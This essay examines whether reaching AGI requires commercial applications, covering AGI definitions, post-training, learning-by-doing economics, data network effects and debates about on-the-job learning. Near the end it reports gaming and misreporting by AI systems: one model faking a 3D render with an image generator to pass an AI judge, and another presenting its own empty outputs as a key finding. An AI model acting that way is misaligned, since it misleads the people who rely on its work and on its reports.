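# Are Applications Necessary for Reaching AGI? How Deployment Feedback and Revenue Shape AI Models

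## What the question asks and how applications could matter

Developers who aim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, disagree about whether they have to sell products to reach it. One developer might sell a companion app, in which people chat with invented characters, and software that looks for defects on a factory line. It would spend the income on training larger models and use abandoned chats and missed defects to correct its existing ones. Another developer with the same goal might build no products and use all its chips for research. People who favour selling expect the research laboratory to run short of money and of feedback from real use. Its staff would answer that running an app mostly teaches a model skills specific to that work.

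Real companies resemble both. MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists an Open Platform for enterprises alongside consumer products such as Talkie, which the investor research site Sacra classifies as a companion app. DeepSeek in China and Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, put research first.

### Terms

An *application* is a product or service in which outside users or customers use a model. When a laboratory's own engineers write code with its model, that is *internal use*, not an application. *Deployment feedback* is information about how a model performs in real use, such as a rating, a correction, an edit that a programmer keeps, or a defective part that factory inspection software passed.

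AGI is harder to define. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires at least the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which it calls human-level rather than economy-level AI. It divides cognition into ten abilities worth 10% each, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and excludes motor skills and touch. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information.

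The argument about applications depends on how AGI is defined. If the target is paid work, a customer's office or factory is part of the test, and a developer without customers has to build imitations of it. If the standard is a well-educated adult, a developer could test for AGI without customers, and data from robot arms would matter little. However, the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero is the one closest to learning on the job. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the well-educated adult as a standard, arguing that human cognition is not general either, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

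These differences affect whether a system counts as AGI. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "I do think we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) shows why the definition matters, because a standard modelled on human ability tests requires parity across the whole range of abilities, and a system with a few deep gaps fails it however well it performs elsewhere. A workable compromise is to define AGI as AI that can do, or learn to do, nearly all the intellectual work people do.

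*General capability* is ability that carries over to tasks unlike those a model was trained on. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) credits Morris and colleagues, who proposed a scale of AGI levels in 2023, with separating depth on specific tasks from breadth across tasks. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, the science journalist Musser writes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. A companion app could make a model much better company without adding to its breadth. To check whether breadth has improved, a developer has to test the model on tasks very different from the app's, before and after training on the app's data.

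### How developers make a model

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. The developer feeds it text, and at each point the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the numbers so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. This lowers the total of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. A probability of one half adds about 0.7 to the total, and a probability of 1% adds about 4.6. Doing this seemingly narrow task well requires grammar and a great deal of knowledge about the world, which is why Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, thinks it leads to broad ability.

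At this stage the model can continue a text but does not reliably answer a question. The next stage, post-training, shapes its behaviour and skills. It usually starts with people or stronger models writing good responses to requests, and the model learns to predict those responses.

Examples are expensive, and recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one. So developers also collect comparisons, in which someone sees two answers and picks the better one. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any answer a score r. In the usual form, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). This probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% when A scores one point higher. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

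Reinforcement learning comes next. The main model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Developers commonly subtract a penalty from the score for drifting far from the starting model, because the reward model is only an approximation and optimising hard against it produces bad answers that score well. In its share sale prospectus, MiniMax describes reinforcement learning from human feedback as a standard procedure that improves how well models follow instructions. In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace the reward model with an automatic check of whether the answer matches the correct one or the code passes its tests, so this training loop needs no users.

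Deployment feedback can enter at almost every stage, and at almost every stage something else could take its place.

| Stage | What outside users could supply | Possible substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from text | Conversations and documents as further text | Books, web pages, machine-written text |
| Post-training on examples | Corrected answers, edits that users kept | Paid writers, stronger models |
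| Reward model | Ratings, choices between two answers, signs that a user gave up | Paid raters, AI raters |
| Reinforcement learning | Real requests to practise on, news of whether the job got done | Simulated tasks, automatic checks |
| Choosing which version to release | A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions | Benchmarks, trials by staff |
| Learning during use | Corrections that the model retains | Internal use |

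Companion chat is an example of an application whose use feeds back into training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes how Meta puts each finished version of its model into an internal interface, where data vendors, user-experience researchers and content specialists try it and comment. Meanwhile, Meta logs millions of conversations from the live product and picks out useful samples. These samples and the internal comments go through annotation into the training set for the next version. The logged conversations are on-policy data, meaning that the current version of the model produced them, so they show faults it still has. Meta uses the internal comments mainly for targeted fixes and safety, and the live traffic for breadth. Even here, part of the feedback comes from people Meta could hire without having a product.

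How well substitutes can replace user feedback is an empirical question. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) claims in its title that users' reactions reveal something language models cannot detect. If so, AI raters cannot fully replace users. More feedback does not necessarily improve a model, however. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) examines when a small model learns from its users during deployment and when it gets worse.

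### Three routes from applications to research

Applications could contribute to AGI most directly by supplying training data, but the value of that data depends on what it contains. A million conversations with a companion chatbot, for example, contain a lot of information about what keeps people talking but little about how to prove theorems.

Researchers can also learn from applications where a model fails. Suppose the factory software misses scratches whenever sunlight hits the line. Even if the images never enter a training set, the team now knows that its model handles glare badly and can look for the cause, which may lie in a part of the design that every other use of the model shares. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, describes something like this when he writes of deploying systems step by step and "learning from their interactions with the world". Altman (2026) also argues in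 *Our principles* for releasing systems in stages because society needs time to adapt to each level of AI. That reason could hold even if release taught OpenAI nothing about building better models.

The third route is money. Unlike the other two, it hardly depends on what the application does, because chips bought with the income from companion chat can train a model for anything. Applications may also attract investment. MiniMax expected its Hong Kong share sale to raise about $490 million after costs and planned to spend around 90% of that on research and development (Liao, 2025, *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*). But investors have also paid for research before there was anything to sell. In 2019, when OpenAI had no commercial product, *The OpenAI Mission* (Brockman and Sutskever) announced a new legal structure designed specifically to raise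 more capital for AGI.

Research also influences applications. MiniMax tells investors that the evolution of its products is rooted in advances in its underlying models. The investor newsletter Douglas Research Insights stresses the opposite direction, in which a growing user base gives MiniMax continuous feedback. But the benefits it names, faster iteration and a better user experience, are gains for the product. A company with a strong model and many users may have the users because of the model, and comparing user counts with benchmark scores will not show which way the influence runs.

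### Three claims and what would test them

People who say that AGI "needs" applications may mean any of three things.

The *technical claim* is that no developer can reach AGI without outside use, however much money it has. A laboratory that reached AGI with no outside users would refute this. If a company with a billion users reached AGI, the claim would remain undecided, because the company might have succeeded without them. As long as people dispute whether anyone has built AGI, the evidence has to be less direct. The claim would be weaker if a laboratory with few or no users kept level with the leaders on broad tests, or if paid raters, simulations and internal use produced the same gains as real users. It would be stronger if an ability that general intelligence requires improved only with real use, when money and computing power were equal and the developer had seriously tried the substitutes.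 Finding a unique signal in user feedback would not be enough unless the signal also improved general capability.

A laboratory without products can still benefit from other companies' applications by training on web text that includes their chatbot conversations, or on answers from their models. Its success would show that a developer can do without its own applications, but it is harder to tell whether the field as a whole could have done without any.

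The *financial claim* is that no one can pay for AGI without application revenue. It can be true even if user feedback is worthless as training data. A laboratory that became a leader with money from investors, a government or an unrelated business would count against it. The hedge fund High-Flyer financed DeepSeek's early work in this way, according to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of a 2024 interview with its founder, Liang Wenfeng. Laboratories that began without products but had to start selling to keep going would count in favour, as would investors who refused to pay until they saw sales. The evidence is hard to interpret because investors often pay today for revenue they expect later. Altman acknowledges that OpenAI buys huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small. Present revenue therefore does not cover the bill, which counts against a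 strict reading of the claim. A looser reading, that AGI needs at least the prospect of application revenue, is consistent with this and much harder to refute.

The *weak claim* is only that applications speed up progress. The test is whether a developer with applications gains general capability faster than it would have without them, so a single counterexample can't settle it. Researchers can answer part of this with controlled experiments, by training otherwise identical models with and without user data and testing both on unrelated tasks. Company accounts can show whether products bring in more than they cost. It would count against the weak claim if products took more staff and chips from research than their revenue funds, or if training on user feedback raised ratings while broader ability stagnated or declined.

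People often use evidence for one claim to argue for another. Large software sales are relevant to the financial claim but don't support the technical one. If a model improves with user ratings, the improvement supports at most the weak claim, unless someone shows that nothing else would have produced it.

### The main positions

The strongest view in favour of applications combines the technical and financial claims. It holds that real work exposes a model to problems no laboratory researcher would think to set, and that only paying customers can fund the research for long enough to reach AGI.

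Others base their argument only on revenue. In an interview reported by 林 (2026) in *Kevin Roose談AGI競賽*, the technology journalist Kevin Roose says that enterprise software pays for the computing power and researchers that longer-term work on AGI requires. According to AI Now Institute's *Generative AI Business Models* (2024), OpenAI's early leaders instead expected AGI to come before profits.

Liang regards products as a by-product of the road to AGI, on which a laboratory spends little effort. He said this to investors in May 2026, according to elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), a Chinese outlet's collection of quotations from the meeting. Institutions that invested in DeepSeek confirmed a transcript to 李 and 温 (2026), in *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, but 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) cautions that neither Liang nor the company had confirmed it. His position still leaves room for applications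 to matter through the revenue they bring in, since TechNode reports that DeepSeek's product and service revenue is meant to support its technical goals.

Another position is that a lab's own use of its models plays the role that others assign to customers. Liang told the same investors that DeepSeek's models should first of all be useful to DeepSeek, and called this the fastest way to AGI. OpenAI sells products on a vast scale, but in *Built for broad benefit* it also expects AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years.

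## What economic theory says about technologies that improve through use

In 1962, Kenneth Arrow built a theory of economic growth on the idea that a technology gets better because people use it. Later economists asked how a general-purpose technology and its applications affect each other, and when data about customers gives a company a lasting lead. This work bears on the dispute about whether reaching AGI requires applications, although most of it concerns aircraft, steam engines and search engines.

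### Learning by doing

In 1936 the aeronautical engineer T. P. Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an airframe fell as a factory built more of them. The Nth airframe took about bN^(−1/3) labour-hours, where b is the number for the first. Each doubling of the number built therefore cut the labour per airframe by about 21%.

*The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (Arrow, 1962) attributes technical progress to experience, whereas economists of the 1950s had treated it as something that came with the passage of time. In Arrow's model, an economy's productivity depends on its total past investment, because people learn from building and installing new equipment. *Perspectives on learning by doing and learning by investing* (Groth, 2016) writes the relation as a power law, in which productivity equals total past investment raised to a power below one. Firms don't set out to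 learn, and what one firm learns spreads quickly to others. Competitors therefore benefit from a firm's experience without paying for it, which leaves the firm with too little reason to invest. An AI developer is in the same position if its rivals copy what it has learned from its customers.

The gains from experience can be large. The Horndal ironworks in Sweden made no new investment for 15 years, yet its output per hour rose by nearly 2% a year. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences* reports that direct labour per B-17 airframe at Boeing's Seattle plant fell from 142,837 hours in September 1941 to 15,316 in August 1944.

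It is harder to show that experience was the cause. Mishina's simplest estimate is that each doubling of total output to date cut labour per B-17 by 27.9%. But monthly output rose too for most of the war, so economies of scale could produce much the same curve. When he accounts for monthly output and one other variable, the estimated effect of experience shrinks to about 18% per doubling. The same problem arises with AI companies, whose users, chips and research staff have tended to grow at the same time.

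According to Geanakoplos in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, Arrow concluded from the psychology of learning that people learn by solving new problems, not through repetition alone. Alwyn Young (1993) went further in *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing*, arguing that if production alone led to endless improvement, technology should have advanced steadily throughout history, since people have always produced things. Instead, for millennia Europeans used a harness that choked their horses, until invaders brought a better one. Young therefore assumes that practice can improve each process only up to a limit, and that only invention supplies new processes.

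Invention also depends on practice in his model, because new technologies usually start out worse than the old ones. Watt's steam engine was at first mainly a pump for mines, and waterwheels and water turbines still supplied 48.2% of the primary power in American manufacturing in 1869. In the model, when markets are small or invention is expensive, nobody invents, and faster learning has no effect. When markets are very large or invention is cheap, inventions arrive faster than experience with them accumulates, and subsidising research does not raise the long-run rate of growth. Between these extremes, both invention and experience limit growth.

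For AI, this suggests that the value of more users depends on what laboratories lack. If they are missing an idea about how models learn that AGI requires, another hundred million users may contribute little. But the speed of progress may depend on users if laboratories already have good methods and don't know where their models fail at real work.

### How a general technology and its applications reward each other

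Applications can also matter because they make the underlying technology worth improving. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) describes how this happens. A general purpose technology, such as the steam engine, the electric motor or the semiconductor, has uses in many industries and much room to improve. It also makes research in those industries more productive. Better motors give toolmakers a reason to design new machine tools, and demand for those tools encourages motor makers to improve their motors further.

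Each side may still invest too little, because it pays the whole cost of its own improvement but receives only part of the benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI developer can improve its model for $10 million and a hospital software company can redesign its product around the model for another $10 million. Either investment alone creates $6 million of value, the two together create $24 million, and the companies split the value equally.

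If both companies invest, each receives $12 million and makes a profit of $2 million. If only one invests, it loses $7 million, while the other receives $3 million without spending anything. Whatever the other does, each company does better by not investing, so neither invests and they miss a joint gain of $4 million.

Another problem arises when the model has more applications. If the hospital company's orders lead the developer to improve the model, law firms and factories benefit too, but the hospital company ignores their gain when it decides how much to spend. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that when the two sides deal only through ordinary market sales, both innovate too little and too late. Both also innovate more slowly because each has difficulty predicting what the other will develop.

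A developer that builds its own applications captures more of the value that the model and applications create together. This is one economic argument for combining a research laboratory with a product business. Long contracts or a large, dependable customer could have a similar effect.

In this theory, applications contribute to the general technology mainly by creating a reason to spend on it. The model would improve just as much if the hospital company paid for it but never shared any records of how doctors used it. The theory therefore supports the financial claim more than the technical one, though it does not show that application revenue is large enough to pay for frontier research.

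### When customer data gives a lasting lead

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) studies companies that use customer data to improve their products. It separates learning across users from learning within one user. Google Maps learns across users, since every driver's journey improves traffic predictions for everyone. A Nest thermostat learns the habits of one household, which doesn't improve the thermostats in other homes.

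In their model, an established company and a new entrant compete for customers over many periods. A company's product is worth s + f(N) to a customer, where s is its value without any data and f(N) is the value added by learning from N periods of sales. Learning stops at some limit. Once both companies have reached their limits, the established company's head start no longer gives it an advantage, and the company with the higher s + f(N) wins every period.

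An entrant with no data can overtake an established company if better algorithms let it gain more from data. Suppose both products are worth 10 to customers without data, and data can add at most 4 to the established product but 6 to the entrant's. At the start, customers choose between a product worth 14 and one worth 10. If the entrant can afford to sell below cost while it learns, its product will eventually be worth 16. Whether this is profitable depends on how fast the entrant learns and how much it values later profits. The established company can also cut its price to keep the entrant from learning.

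A data lead lasts when a company keeps learning from its data for a long time and rivals cannot get as much out of theirs. Hagiu and Wright don't think this is common. In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, written for managers, they say that people usually greatly overestimate the advantage data gives.

A company whose product learns about each user separately may keep its customers for years without the underlying model improving. A companion chatbot that remembers a user's job, family and favourite jokes becomes harder to leave, because a rival would have to learn all of it again. Hagiu and Wright find that, other things equal, the winning company earns less from this kind of learning than from learning across users, because customers who expect to become attached demand a lower price.

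Combining the two kinds can create a true network effect, in which people want to choose whatever they expect others to choose. If users expect it to be hard to switch later, they care which product will attract the most users, because that product will improve the most. Hagiu and Wright think Google probably benefits from this effect in search, even though trying Bing is free.

### An illustration of diminishing returns

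How strong a feedback loop is depends on how much each additional piece of data improves the product. As an illustration, suppose that a model's error on some task falls as n^(−0.1), where n is the number of recorded interactions. Ten times the data multiplies the error by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, and so cuts it by about 21%. Doubling the data cuts it by about 7%. Halving the error takes 1,024 times the data. For a product that starts with an error of 10%, the figures are:

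| Interactions | Error | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10.0% | |
| 10 million | 7.9% | 2.1 points |
| 100 million | 6.3% | 1.6 points |
| 1 billion | 5.0% | 1.3 points |

The first step takes 9 million more interactions and the last takes 900 million. On this curve, a company with ten times its rival's data always has 21% less error. But the gap that customers notice narrows as both companies collect more data, from 2.1 points when the rival has a million interactions to 1.3 when it has 100 million.

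Now suppose that users respond to quality, so that a 1% fall in error attracts 1% more users, and that data grows in proportion to users. If an advertising campaign brings in 10% more users, error falls by about 1%. That attracts 1% more users, whose data lowers error by another 0.1%, and the effect soon dies out. In total, the number of users rises by about 11% instead of 10%. It would keep growing without more advertising only if a 1% fall in error attracted at least 10% more users.

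*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (Novikov, 2026) explains where such curves can come from. In its simplest model, a learner masters each situation the first time it comes up and never forgets it, so its error is the chance that the next situation is new. If there are 1,000 equally common situations, about 37% remain unfamiliar after 1,000 encounters and under 1% after 5,000, and further use then teaches almost nothing. If a few situations are common and a great many are rare, the learner always has more to learn, but new situations come up less and less often, and error falls as a power of the number of encounters. The exponent is 0.1 when the frequency of the kth most common situation falls off roughly as k^(−1.11).

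Rare situations are a good reason to learn from real users, but a weaker reason to think real users are necessary, because a developer who knows which rare cases matter can train on them deliberately. Novikov treats the choice of training data as a problem in its own right.

Use improves a model much more when it brings new kinds of tasks. Suppose the developer of a coding assistant with 10 million recorded sessions adds tax advice, where it has 1,000 examples and an error of 50%. If the same curve applies, 9,000 more tax examples would cut that error to about 40%, while another 9,000 coding sessions would cut the coding error by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. A business that keeps entering new fields can therefore keep its feedback loop strong, unlike one with a single popular product.

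### What user data is worth in web search

Web search offers a test because search engines learn from clicks and Google has far more users than Microsoft's Bing. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), a revision of a study first issued in January 2025, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues measured how much additional data improves search results and whether better results attract users.

The researchers recruited 2,354 desktop users in the United States, whose browsers recorded their searches, and randomly assigned them to a control group or one of three treatments. The first treatment group had to choose a search engine. The researchers offered the second group $10 to change their default for two days and did not tell them to change back. They offered the third group money, usually $10, to switch for two weeks, and then had them choose again.

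Only 1.2% of Google users who had to choose a search engine picked Bing. Among those who accepted $10 to use Bing for two weeks, 33% chose to keep using it afterward. Much of Google's lead therefore came from people who had never properly tried Bing, which has little to do with user data improving the search engine.

For some of the paid switchers, the researchers reversed the order of Bing's ordinary results. These users rated the results as worse, but Bing's market share fell by only an estimated 3.4 percentage points. The standard error was 2.9 points, so the true effect could be zero or as much as 9 points. Even so, users in this market don't seem to respond to quality as strongly as a feedback loop requires.

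To measure the value of data, Allcott and colleagues took 43,991 search terms for which Bing had no record over the previous year and followed them for another year. They compared each term with itself over time, because some terms are easier to answer than others. They counted only the changes in clicks that came from a change in the top-ranked result, because clicks can also change for other reasons. After a news story, for example, people who search early may click more than people who search later, whatever Bing shows them.

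More data improved the results. Each doubling of past searches for a term raised the share of users who clicked on the top result by a roughly constant amount, averaging about half a percentage point over a term's first 5,000 searches. The researchers estimate that Bing's overall click rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8% if it had Google's data. There was plenty left to learn, since more than 38.7% of Bing searches used terms that people had entered fewer than 100 times in a year.

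Together, the two halves form a weak feedback loop. In simulations, feedback from data added only about 1% to the effect of other changes on market shares. Forcing Google to share its search and click data left its market share at 88.9%. By contrast, removing switching costs, inattention and mistaken beliefs about quality raised Bing's market share from 11% to 24%.

Allcott and colleagues call their estimates of data's value more speculative than their experimental results. They had to extrapolate from new search terms to popular ones, and their main calculation leaves out any improvement on one term that comes from data on another, although including it gave similar results. Bing also already had a lot of data. A young AI company would improve more with each addition of data, and a user's explanation of what is wrong with an answer provides more information than a click. The study is therefore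 more useful as evidence against assuming that a large user base leads to runaway improvement than as a forecast for chatbots.

### The missing premise about transfer

These theories explain why a product improves at what people use it for. They support conclusions about general capability only if what a model learns in one application carries over to unrelated work.

Young makes that premise explicit. He assumes that learning in any industry raises productivity in all the others that still have something to learn. He cites craftsmen who had cast church bells and turned out to be good at casting bronze cannons, and clockmakers who helped build Britain's early industrial machines. But both cases involve closely related skills, and Young assumes equal spillovers across the whole economy partly for mathematical convenience. Groth notes that what one industry learns is sometimes of little use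 to another.

The other theories don't explain whether learning through use produces general skill either. Hagiu and Wright measure learning by how much customers value the product. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg explain why demand from applications makes a general technology worth improving, but customers pay for the improvements they need, which may be lower prices or faster replies. Novikov acknowledges that his model leaves out transfer and generalisation, since it treats each situation as either mastered or not. He also shows that different mechanisms can produce learning curves of the same shape, so we can't tell from a smooth fall in a chatbot's error rate whether it has learned a general skill or only covered more cases.

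The premise could hold to different degrees. Suppose each point of improvement in an application brings t points of improvement on unrelated tasks. If t is zero, a developer would have to gather experience of every kind of intellectual work separately to reach AGI, and a billion companion chats would provide only one kind. If t is close to one, a single demanding application could bring a model much closer to AGI.

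## Arguments over whether a general intelligence must learn on the job

Some researchers would avoid the problem of transfer by building a system that starts a job knowing little about it and learns as it works, like a new employee. Deployment might then be part of developing a general intelligence, as well as a way to sell it.

### Sutskever's new recruit

In Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever argued that the term AGI has misled people by suggesting a finished mind that can already do everything. By that standard, he said, a human being is not an AGI, because people start with a foundation of skills and learn the rest as they go. He compared the superintelligence he envisions to a brilliant, eager 15-year-old who could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Its release would include a period of trial and error.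 Sutskever agreed when Patel summed this up as a mind that can learn every job, rather than one that already knows how to do them all.

Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, plans by default to build superintelligence without selling weaker systems first. He said it would still release the system gradually, mainly because people can't imagine very powerful AI until they see it. Patel added an engineering reason, arguing that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became more reliable mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them.

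Sutskever compares the system he has in mind to a 15-year-old who can learn jobs but hasn't yet done any. If AGI means AI that can do, *or learn to do*, nearly all intellectual work, this system would already be AGI before deployment made it a good doctor. The technical claim that AGI needs applications therefore also assumes that nobody can build such a learner without first deploying earlier versions.

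Sutskever does not argue for that premise. He thinks the obstacle is that models generalise much worse than people do, and he compares two students to explain why. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. Today's models resemble the first student, because developers train them on every programming problem they can find. Feedback from a single application could easily give a model more practice of that kind. Sutskever wants models to have the second student's aptitude, and he expects that to come from research.

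### Patel's workforce of copies

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said part of her job was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that he could easily train a model to do that. Patel thinks this misses why employers value people, who can learn a new task from a few words of explanation. Each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and the biologist will have some other small task tomorrow, so building a training process for each variation and task is impractical.

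He also sees a contradiction in AI companies paying for practice environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. If models will soon learn on the job, he argues, most of this work is pointless, and if they won't, AGI is not close. He concedes that teaching common tools once, before release, makes sense. But most jobs also depend on company-specific knowledge, which models had no reliable way to acquire.

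Once models can learn at work, Patel expects a developer to put copies in different jobs and train a central model on what they all learn. People can't merge their memories this way, so a model present in every occupation might become superintelligent without redesigning itself.

Patel expects diminishing returns, however. The first thousand copies working as consultants would each learn a great deal and the next thousand less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. Suppose, for illustration, that a revealing problem comes up once in every 10,000 months of work. A thousand copies would have about a 10% chance of meeting it in a given month, while 100,000 copies would almost certainly meet it, about ten times on average. Another 900,000 copies would mostly meet the same problem again.

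Patel describes this pooled learning as the main driver of progress *beyond* AGI, so his argument does not show that a developer needs a workforce of deployed copies to reach AGI. He also expects rivals to reproduce each advance in on-the-job learning quickly, since supposed flywheels such as user engagement in chat have done little to reduce competition.

A reader's comment on the essay suggests that pooling could also help models that learn poorly. Even if a group of AI agents needs a thousand times as much data as a person, it may learn a job faster when tens of thousands of copies gather data at once. The agents could learn from customers which skills they lack, then build their own training tasks. But the commenter notes that this would not teach them to win a war, because nobody can send a thousand copies into a thousand wars. The same limit applies to founding a company or running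 a central bank, where each attempt takes years and changes the conditions for the next.

### The case for learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that a model might need experience because imitating people can make it competent in many fields but probably not superhuman in the most important ones. The supply of human writing good enough to improve a strong model is running out, and it doesn't include discoveries people haven't made yet. Experience doesn't run out in the same way, because a better system attempts harder things and so produces more useful data.

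They want systems to learn over months or years instead of starting afresh with each conversation. They also want "grounded rewards", which measure the results of a system's actions. If an expert scores a cake recipe just by reading it, a model can learn only to write recipes that look good to experts. If someone eats the cake and says how it tasted, the model can learn that an odd-looking recipe works. An assistant for language students could similarly learn from their exam results.

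Many of these signals would be easiest to get from a product. A company whose health app has a million users has their sleep and heart-rate records, while its rivals would have to recruit volunteers. But Silver and Sutton also give examples that don't require customers, including laboratory instruments, carbon dioxide measurements and a simulator that estimates a material's strength. They also suggest that little human feedback could be needed. A user might say whether the assistant is helping, and that answer would adjust which measurements count as success, while the measurements guide most of the learning.

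This is an argument that a superhuman system needs to act and see the results. It supports the need for applications only where a developer has no other way to see those results.

### What systems have learned without customers

Go is the best-known game in which a system surpassed people without learning from customers. In self-play, a program plays against copies of itself, the rules determine who won, and training makes the kinds of play that won more likely. The opponent improves along with the program, so the games stay difficult. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned this way and discovered strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play.

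Mathematics can work similarly when a computer can check every step of a proof. DeepMind's AlphaProof began with around 100,000 formal proofs derived from human mathematics. It then generated about 100 million more by trying to prove statements and using a proof checker to accept or reject each attempt. According to Silver and Sutton, it was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

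These results show that a system can exceed human ability without outside users, but not that self-play leads to general ability. Sutskever told Patel that self-play appealed to him because it turns computing power into training data, but that its traditional form is too narrow, teaching skills such as negotiation, conflict and strategy. He thinks related methods are now used in language models, for example when one model proposes an answer and another is rewarded for finding mistakes in it. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that systems trained in simulators failed to transfer to open-ended problems, where success has no single precise definition.

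Programming lies between Go and ordinary office work. A model can run its code and see whether it passes the tests, and the laboratory's own engineers can judge whether the result is useful. For these reasons, Reed (2026) treats coding as an exception in *The Goodhart Singularity*, although he is one of the strongest defenders of the view that progress needs deployment. He points out that the code on the internet is a record of the work itself, whereas a biography of a president only describes the president's work.

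### Where success is hard to check

Reed disputes the idea that AI researchers sealed inside a data centre could quickly produce a superintelligence good at everything. He argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data to let models practise most jobs. Learning more from each example would not help where there are no examples. He says simulations could not provide the missing practice either, because their designers don't know what success looks like in work they have yet to understand. He concludes that models would have to get that practice by being deployed across the economy.

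Reed says that Claude can write compelling advice about the card game Dominion but can't win at it, because its training rewarded advice that looks good. This may be a weak example. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the best models went within six months from struggling with Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, to winning more than 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. But players find out immediately whether they have won a video game. Most employers can't tell a model immediately whether its work succeeded, so Reed's worry is stronger in their case.

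The Remote Labor Index shows how serious the worry is. It gives AI agents freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators compare the results with work by paid professionals. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, describes an AI judge that opened the files and decided whether a client would accept them. Researchers calibrated the judge on earlier models, and it matched the human acceptance rate of about 3%. On two newer models it accepted far more work than people did, 17.9% against 6.25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 18.8% against 8.33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

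If people and the AI judge evaluated the same projects, people had rejected at least 65% of the GPT-5.5 work that the AI judge accepted. Using such a judge as the reward in training would teach a model to produce more work that the judge accepts but people reject. In one project, GPT-5.5 was supposed to build a 3D model of a bathroom and render it. It built a crude, malformed model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture instead of rendering the model. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the geometry, which requires the same software skills that the agents lack.

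However, the people who caught the fake were paid evaluators, not customers. The judge's failure is evidence that developers still need human judgement in this kind of work, which they can buy. They could also grade more projects by hand and recalibrate the judge, which ranked the models well even though it overrated the newest ones. The argument for using a product instead is about cost, because hiring experts in every occupation would be expensive and a product might bring in the same judgements for less.

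Evaluators are less helpful when nobody knows the right answer until people act. Reed draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that markets bring out preferences and knowledge that no planner has. An expert can judge whether a restaurant's business plan is sensible but can't know whether the restaurant will fill up, and a simulation can't contain that information if it doesn't exist until the restaurant opens.

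This seems right, but it applies to people too. Even a talented restaurateur has to open a new restaurant to find out whether it will succeed, and we don't think she is less intelligent for that. An AGI would have to learn from an opening as well as she does, but it wouldn't have to know the outcome beforehand.

Reed anticipates this reply. Researchers in an isolated data centre might try to invent a learning method that would let the system master any job soon after release. But he asks how they would know that one method was better than another without testing them on varied real problems. Sutskever's account leaves out this need for real problems, which is the strongest part of the technical case for deployment. If a method worked well in simulated offices but failed in real ones, its inventors might not find out until they released it.

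A laboratory has other sources of real problems. It can use its own accounts and research, pay professionals to bring in their work, or hold back some occupations during development and test the method on them at the end. Reed notes in a footnote that AI companies could build factories and have workers wear cameras and motion sensors. He thinks this would still tie the speed of progress to the real economy, partly because it would cost so much. But if it is possible, the strict technical claim is false, leaving only the weaker claim that doing without outside customers would be slow and expensive.

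### What tests of real work measure

Benchmarks do not measure everything that matters in a job, so a laboratory may need to look beyond them to improve its models. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics, planning research and writing short articles. Its staff graded the results against the standard they expect of colleagues. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

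The models did better on well-defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped answers at a length so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart when asked for one in Epoch's style, despite having many examples to follow.

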